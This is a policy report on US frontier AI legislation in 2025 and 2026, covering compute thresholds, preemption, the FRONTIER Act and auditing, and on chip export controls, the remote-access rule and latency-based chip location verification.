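The wording of the state laws shows that they took their threshold from Biden's order, which covered models that used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047, SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeat this phrase almost exactly, and it is too awkward for several drafters to have invented separately. SB 1047 also adopted the order's definition of a large cluster, including its figures for computing power and link speed. CSIS concludes that the order's threshold is still the reference point for most state bills.

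But the state drafters might well have chosen 10^26 without Biden's order. Anyone in 2024 who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones would have looked for a round number a little above GPT-4's training compute, and 10^26 is the next power of ten. The drafters could also have taken the idea of a compute threshold from the EU. CSIS found many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups involved in both the state bills and the EU's code of practice, so the idea could have spread through them as well as through documents.

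The order probably protected the threshold from some criticism, because a number the federal government already used was easier to defend than one a state senator had chosen independently.

The state laws copied their compute threshold from Biden's executive order but use it for a different purpose. The order would have given the government notice of planned training runs and a list of large clusters. The laws mostly produce documents about finished models, and the cluster definition did not survive the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 would give an inspector no data on what a data centre was computing.

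The state laws improved the definition in one respect. BIS never settled whether later fine-tuning counts toward a model's compute total. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count it, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. This closes a loophole, because developers now do much of their training after the first long run.

### The campaign to override state laws

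Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove this moratorium from the bill.

The White House kept trying to limit state AI rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to look for state rules that interfered with the commission's work. Late that year Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, then gave up. In December Trump signed an order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to restrict some of their federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light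 national framework that would override existing and future state rules.

Industry money followed in August 2025, when Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. An opposing network, Public First, set out to raise $50 million. One of its founders, the former congressman Brad Carson, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that fought preemption. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes the contest as a $150 million war.

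The campaign for the moratorium did not start as a reaction to a compute threshold, which rules out the simplest version of the crowding-out argument. When the House passed the moratorium, no state had a frontier AI law in force. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and New York's legislature had not yet passed the RAISE Act. The moratorium's supporters were complaining mostly about a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and the hundreds of other AI bills in state legislatures.

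The frontier laws did give the campaign targets and probably donors. The fight over SB 1047 had already brought together the opponents Leicht described, and the RAISE Act gave the campaign a reason to spend against its sponsor. This is better evidence of crowding out than anything that followed Biden's reporting requirement. For the lasting regime, it matters more whether the campaign made stronger rules less likely, and the 2026 bills suggest that it had not by then.

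### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. According to Bullock, Trahan agreed because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed officials that April.

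Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions came almost verbatim from SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the provision that would make CAISI permanent came from an older bipartisan bill. Mythos created the political will, and drafters already had texts to work from, as people who want draft laws ready before a crisis had hoped.

The draft's requirements for checking developers went well beyond those in the state laws. Large developers would have had to hire an auditor within a year of the law's passage and repeat the audit every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Auditors would have had access to unredacted records. CAISI would have licensed the auditors and could have ordered extra audits, for example after an incident. It would also have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029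 and could have paid technical experts more than the usual government rates, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce or pass laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years.

These audits would have examined a company's safety procedures. No provision required anyone to count chips or measure a training run, although an auditor with full access to records could have compared a company's declared compute with its logs.

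### Who thought it a good trade

The sponsors said that AI policy could "only be built to last if it's written by both parties". That is a reasonable lesson to draw from the fate of Biden's reporting duty.

Safety groups mostly disagreed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Carson called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard set by states into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the protections too weak to justify overriding state laws. A commission of House Democrats said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

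Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but "net-negative" as written.

Bullock supports the framework mainly because it would build federal capacity. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, the federal government will have to regulate it, and it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. Leicht makes the same point. Federal rulemaking would also fix a weakness in the Illinois law, which has developers pay their own auditors and barely defines a proper audit. Auditors therefore have a reason to compete by being lenient. CAISI could have set minimum standards and revoked licences. Bullock also noted that the draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate.

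Bullock objects to how far the override would reach. A court would probably judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its text says it regulates. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, the draft might have overridden child-safety rules for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. It would also have blocked laws that states might have passed from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be much clearer. Because Congress rarely passes AI laws, he fears that the 2026 framework would have stayed in place.

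That is the crowding-out argument applied to a stronger rule, and it is somewhat persuasive. But the state laws also gave their defenders something to bargain with. In 2025, supporters of preemption offered almost nothing in return for a ten-year ban on state laws. A year later, Obernolte was offering audits and a funded federal agency in return for much narrower preemption lasting three years. He probably would have had little reason to offer either if states had passed nothing.

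### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would limit the override to catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and leave states free to regulate child safety, consumer protection and how companies use AI. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the override targets closely related laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and gives no end date for it.

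The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law grants this power. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. In June the administration had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 with export controls, which Congress designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no such hearing.

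The narrower override won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was only partly persuaded, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

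Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should do the checking. The bill would rely on private auditors licensed by the government. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) replies that no independent market for such audits exists yet, so the government should do the work itself at first and hand it over gradually. ARI's argument is stronger for the next few years. Many firms already knew how to check the fuel bills and meter readings that auditors reviewed for Europe's carbon market, but very few know how to audit a frontier AI developer.

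Officials would review the bill's 10^26 threshold at least every two years and set it where it best captures dangerous models, taking better algorithms into account. Oddly, they could only raise it. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every nine months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations when the bill becomes law would take about 1.6 × 10^25 two years later. Even if their review showed that the threshold was too high, officials could not lower it.

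### Regulating companies instead of models

The FRONTIER Act still uses compute to determine which developers it covers, but their duties depend on spending and revenue. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. The strictest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed auditor, applies above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

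This moves part of the way towards a proposal by Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested applying frontier AI rules to companies according to something like their total spending on AI research, with no threshold for individual models. Developers now improve models through later training and by letting them compute for longer before answering, so the size of the main training run is a weaker guide to a model's abilities. Some of the worst risks also arise inside a company before it releases anything, for instance when it uses a new model to do its own research or fails to protect its secrets. A rule that begins with a particular model can miss both these improvements and these risks. Anthropic suggested something similar to legislators the same year, with cut-offs based on revenue or spending.

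One objection is that spending is also a poor guide to danger. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on R1, though the experiments leading up to it cost far more. A spending test could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and could cover a very large one whose AI products are harmless. It also doesn't identify which model a regulator should examine. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 would combine the two approaches by covering a model that cost over $5 million in computing power if its developer spent over $100 million on models in the previous year.

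Company-based thresholds have the stronger case in domestic law, because accountants already audit spending and a regulator could check it much more easily than the total compute used in training. Compute thresholds are better suited to a treaty, since an American inspector has little reason to trust a Chinese laboratory's accounts, whereas both sides can count chips. If Congress dropped the compute threshold altogether, it might get a better safety law but lose one of the few definitions that an international regime could borrow. The FRONTIER Act avoids this tradeoff for now by keeping both tests.

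### Where the bills stand

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no step after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on talks over a separate Senate bill between John Thune, the Republican leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and overridden state laws. As in the House, the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts.

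By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could vote only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. In October Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was circulating her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework is worth having only if it overrides state laws.

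In early September the sponsors of the state laws, Sen. Scott Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent third parties to verify it, according to Wiener's office. Their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, says that such coordinated efforts are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Passing a modest law had evidently not persuaded them that the problem was solved. But none of their three laws gives a verifier any means of checking such an agreement, and the letter leaves the companies to work that out.

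## Chip export licensing after the Diffusion Rule (2025 and 2026)

When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. In the meantime, the US government unblocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed sales of a much stronger chip, and withdrew a draft replacement before the public could comment on it.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its fast memory suits it to running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss, mostly on chips it could no longer sell. In July the government reversed itself, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from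 China in return for licences.

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and mentioned American proposals to track chips. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Congress had not passed any tracking requirement, but the proposals alone gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust the hardware.

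On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026, BIS put the decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Lawfare describes the policy as based on the belief that America does better by selling chips and taking a share of the proceeds than by leaving the market to Chinese chipmakers.

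Hardly any sales followed. Beijing held up the purchases that Washington had approved, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence.

The January rule also kept the Bureau of Industry and Security's presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company could therefore apply to install H200s in Shenzhen with some hope of success, while its subsidiary in Malaysia could expect a refusal. Yet the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre without a licence. These incentives are backwards for verification, because American officials are much more likely to get into a building in Malaysia than one in Shenzhen.

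### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress wanted limits that the administration couldn't waive. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other adversaries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members attach measures to it that might never get their own vote.

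Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with White House support. Negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the compromise text, which they published the day before Trump announced the H200 sales.

Congress dropped the bill in December, but its core principles went into the January rule on the H200, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The rule does resemble the bill, since it requires exporters seeking a licence to certify that there is enough American supply and that sales to China will not delay American orders. The principles carried over quickly, but they are of little use to a verification regime because the certificates concern who gets chips first and give no information about where the chips go.

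### The draft withdrawn in March 2026

In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft of the promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review. Press reports described a worldwide licensing system with stricter requirements for larger purchases. A purchase of fewer than about 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would get a light review. For 200,000 or more, the buyer's government might have to give security guarantees or invest in American data centres. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March.

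The March draft was closer to the Diffusion Rule than anything BIS later adopted, because it covered the whole world and tied large purchases to commitments from governments. It would have sorted buyers by order size, which might have avoided the complaint that Washington ranked Portugal below Spain. But BIS never published the text, so only officials who still have the draft can reuse it, whereas anyone can copy a clause from the GAIN AI Act.

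### What prompted the November rule

American officials had known for years that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that American export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from serving Chinese customers. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign training runs, but BIS never finished the rule. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it.

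A scandal over Megaspeed International then drew attention to the gap. The Singapore company rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested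 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea, since The Information had already reported, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, that officials were completing the work. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, whereas a lasting regime would need an agency with its own expertise. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a 2026 executive order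 substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

### Licences for data centres with Chinese customers

The main part of the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on what the buyer will do with the chips. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or their subsidiaries. The same applies to companies based in Macau and in the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

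"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

A single customer reaches the limit with 758 H100s, or with only 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have a TPP of about 40,000 each and fill roughly four standard racks. The cluster threshold in Biden's 2023 order was about 67 times higher. At top speed, 758 H100s would need 77 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than two years to perform 10^26. A customer at the limit could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, so the rule applies well below the scale of the largest training runs.

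BIS also counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. This closes the gap in Biden's order, under which a company could have split a cluster between two buildings. Unlinked sites still count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unlinked data centres. That would work poorly for one big training run but well for running trained models for customers.

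The licence requirement continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the limit to a Chinese company, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat gives an operator a reason to comply only if it expects to buy more American chips.

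Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, unsurprisingly given the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The rule gets around those opinions by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. It doesn't forbid the business, because BIS will consider applications case by case.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. But these systems run on the same chips that train language models, and a rack can switch between the two uses within minutes. To enforce the exemption, someone would have to establish what the chips are computing, which is the hardest part of verification. BIS requires operators to investigate who owns their customers, but operators can't tell from a company's ownership what it runs.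 A customer at the 758-chip limit is also far too small to show up on satellite images, so the government will depend on operators' own records.

### Five countries and the chip factories

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Shipments to US-based companies and their subsidiaries in these five countries need no licence if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while local competitors wait for approval.

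Those reports may be the most useful thing the rule produces for later verification, since they could give BIS a running list of American-owned chips in five countries that have been central to the smuggling problem. But the list would record deliveries, so unless exporters also have to report when chips move, inspectors couldn't use it to determine what should be in a building today. Avellar and Grunewald make the same complaint about BIS's existing files.

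The rule also requires factories that make and package chips to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless certain evidence rebuts the presumption. BIS has reduced the ways that designers in some countries can rebut it. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering their own AI chips from foreign factories through designers elsewhere.

BIS also warned that it might restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, require licences for more of their chip purchases, or lower their standing in the export control system. The Diffusion Rule had offered governments larger allowances in return for assurances, but the new rule relies on penalties.

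### Revival or replacement

| Subject | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that need licences | all, with exemptions for allies and small orders | the countries restricted before 2025, plus five |
| Limits on quantity | caps for countries and approved operators | no country caps |
| Renting to Chinese companies | allied buyers promised not to rent enough for a 10^26 training run | licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |
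| Closed model weights | licence needed above 10^26 operations | no control |
| Information from operators | audits, regular reports and inspections for approved operators | customer checks, and shipment reports for American companies in the five countries |
| Foreign-made chips | American law applies worldwide | kept |
| Chips sent abroad for manufacturing | licence exception | kept |

The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, which had stayed in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing it, but it mainly replaces the old controls with new ones. The Diffusion Rule allocated chips among countries, while the new rule applies according to the customer's nationality. It still requires licences for sales to places like Malaysia, but a buyer in Lisbon no longer needs one unless it rents too much computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule does not restore the arrangement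 that gave operators more chips if they let outsiders count them.

BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. The less important is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies send restricted chips abroad for development, production and storage. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to chips made abroad with American technology. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Before the Diffusion Rule, the foreign direct product rule covered shipments only to certain countries and to Chinese-owned buyers. Without the extension, a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a Malaysian company might fall outside American law, and the new duties would be easy to avoid. The later rule therefore relies on text from the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had condemned. This extension is the clearest carry-over from that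 rule, and as a legal power it is easier to keep than an inspection programme, which needs staff.

BIS's handling of the Diffusion Rule also created confusion that a proper repeal would have avoided. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for chip sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its own worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing. Companies began asking whether the 2023 requirement still applied. In May 2026, BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to explain that it did.

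The new rule, like the Diffusion Rule, is an interim final rule that BIS issued without advance notice, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. But it took effect on publication, without the delay that let opponents stop the Diffusion Rule before anyone had to comply with it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

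Many in Congress did not trust the administration to keep its own controls. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries, as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. In April Banks introduced a Senate version, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026). In July its supporters got it into the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export.

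Senator Jim Banks's office presented his bill as supporting the president by writing Trump's own restrictions into law (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), but the bill also gives Congress a say over the president's licences. The July text shortened the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China from two years to 18 months, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The report also described significant technology industry opposition to all three bills. China's government attacked the bills too, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

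By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November Tiahrt urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the bill for the sake of the American AI chip industry (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

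Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, and describes the negotiated terms. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls with America's. Negotiators softened its maintenance rules, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be completely banned from servicing them. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act at a similar stage a year earlier.

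### What a statute would change

BIS ended the Diffusion Rule in practice with a press release and an instruction to its enforcement staff. Neither would be enough to end a ban passed by Congress. A president who wanted to allow Blackwell chip sales to China within the 18 months would have to persuade Congress to change the law, or openly ignore it.

A statute would also settle whether BIS has the authority to regulate remote access. The November rule covers rented computing power by relying on a reading of export law that fits poorly with BIS's earlier opinions. If Congress wrote remote access into the law, operators could no longer argue that BIS has exceeded its powers, and a later administration would still have clear authority even if it repealed the details.

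But the chip ban would be temporary. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026 and the ban's term ran from then, the ban could lapse in mid-2028, during a presidential campaign. The EU's trial carbon market also had an end date, but the law already provided for a second phase. The reported terms of the AI Overwatch Act include no successor to the ban.

Trump reportedly weighed restrictions against his talks with Xi, which made American controls look negotiable and therefore unreliable as a threat. Writing the controls into law makes the threat firmer, but the president then needs votes in Congress before he can promise Beijing that he will lift them in return for inspections.

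The MATCH Act poses a different risk, because forcing Dutch policy through American law may get quicker results but weaken Dutch cooperation. Much of the burden would fall on ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. A lasting verification regime would depend on ASML as one of its bottlenecks, and the Netherlands would have to agree to any role for the company in monitoring where new chip factories appear.

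### The lost-leverage argument

Hardware-based verification works only while most advanced chips come from a few companies in countries willing to cooperate. It also requires an incentive for governments that would rather not be inspected, and access to the best chips is the obvious candidate.

Critics argue that export controls weaken both advantages. When Chinese companies can't rely on American chips, they buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the revenue pays for better Chinese chips. Each reversal in Washington gives them another reason to switch, because a chip permitted this year may be unavailable the next. Eventually, the critics say, China will make enough chips for itself. TSMC's records will then leave out a large share of the world's AI chips, and threatening to withhold American ones will no longer give Washington leverage. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this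 argument, though the argument may still be right.

How far this has gone is hard to measure, partly because Huawei doesn't publish its production totals. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but other estimates were several times higher. In September 2025 the press reported that Huawei was aiming to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, about four fifths of an H100's, so 600,000 of them would equal about 475,000 H100s. Chipmakers worldwide had already sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so meeting that target would add little more than 2% to the stock. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but in smaller numbers.

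Defenders of the controls say this gap exists because the controls work. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines, so Chinese factories have to make fine circuits on older equipment, with more steps and more defective chips. American rules also restrict sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. On this view, the controls on machines and memory slow Chinese chip production, even if the controls on finished chips increase demand for it. The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on machines, so it is a more direct answer to the lost-leverage argument than the AI Overwatch Act.

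Defenders can add that China began trying to make its own chips before the American controls of October 2022. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial plan in 2015. The events of 2025 and 2026 partly support them. If controls were the main cause of the shift to domestic chips, allowing H200 exports should have slowed it, but Beijing kept its companies from buying the chip. A critic could reply that the April 2025 ban on the H20 had already persuaded Chinese leaders not to depend on Washington again, and that one year is too short a test.

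The trade in rented computing power suggests that Chinese companies still depend on American chips. They paid to use chips in Malaysia, and smugglers kept moving chips into China, as Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December. There would be little reason to do this if domestic chips were plentiful and good enough. The November rule lets BIS license such access case by case, so officials could require operators to keep records of what their Chinese customers run, in buildings that inspectors can enter with the consent of Malaysia or Thailand. If BIS refuses nearly everyone, those customers have more reason to use Huawei's chips at home, where American officials would see much less.

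The critics' case is stronger over the long term than on present figures. Ansari estimates that monitoring hardware built into chips would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest. The very large gap in 2026 could be much smaller by then, and chips made in China will carry such hardware only if Beijing agrees.

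## Checking where chips are (2025 and 2026)

Ansari's date of 2032 applies to hardware that meters or limits what a chip does. *Location verification* means checking, after a sale, that a chip is still where its owner says it is. It needs much less new hardware, because the chips Nvidia already sells contain most of the necessary parts. In May 2025 it was a proposal in a Senate bill. By December 2026 Nvidia was requiring it of some customers, and Beijing had cited it as a reason to distrust American chips.

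### Turning a delay into a distance

The most promising method relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that is new each time, so nobody can prepare an answer in advance. The server signs this message so that the chip can recognise a genuine request. The chip signs the number with its own key and returns it. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and records how long the exchange took.

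The delay limits the distance because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km in optical fibre. The signal makes the trip twice, so

greatest possible distance = speed × delay ÷ 2.

Suppose a cloud company in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, has bought chips, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of them after 3 milliseconds. Signals in fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 km away. Even at the full speed of light, it would be at most 450 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in China.

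A slow reply proves much less, because a delay of 30 milliseconds would fit a chip in Shenzhen but also one in Johor on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so interference only makes a chip look further away than it is. For that reason, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats an unusually slow reply as suspicious. Satellite positioning signals, by contrast, are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

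Routers and indirect cables add delay, and at fibre speed every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance from a landmark. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy around the world.

### Accuracy, cost and limits

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made an early case for the method in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If it needed 500 landmarks, that would be less than $2,000 for each. This might pay for rented servers, but not for people to investigate the results.

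CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is more cautious. It compares methods by whether a regulator could verify the result, and by how accurate, secure and easy to repeat they are. It favors pings, the signals exchanged with landmarks, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads. Pings did better than inventory software, video inspections and posting chips back for examination, and they cost less than visits as the number of chips grows. CSET called the cost of a system "feasible but non-trivial".

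CSET's best case for accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites Tech Times. At fibre speed, that would require keeping unexplained delay below about a third of a millisecond. Other research has found median errors of up to 100 km. Either level of accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish Johor from Singapore or to determine which side of the China-Vietnam border a nearby chip is on.

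For a treaty, 32 km is a more serious limit. If the treaty allows 10,000 chips to run in one building, a verifier needs to confirm that they are there. A ping can't distinguish that building from a warehouse in the next town, so someone still has to go and count the chips.

Pings also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Johor, the chips still respond from Johor, which is why BIS dealt with remote access in a separate rule in November 2026. Data centres with no outside connection can't respond to pings. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Forwarding a landmark's message from Johor to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would fail because the detour takes too long, but someone who extracted the chip's key could put it in a decoy in Johor that would respond on time. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip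 appear to be in a permitted location.

CSET concludes that location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. That is a fair assessment of their value to BIS, which is short of staff. If a thousand chips at one site stopped responding in the same week, for example, inspectors would have a reason to visit that site first.

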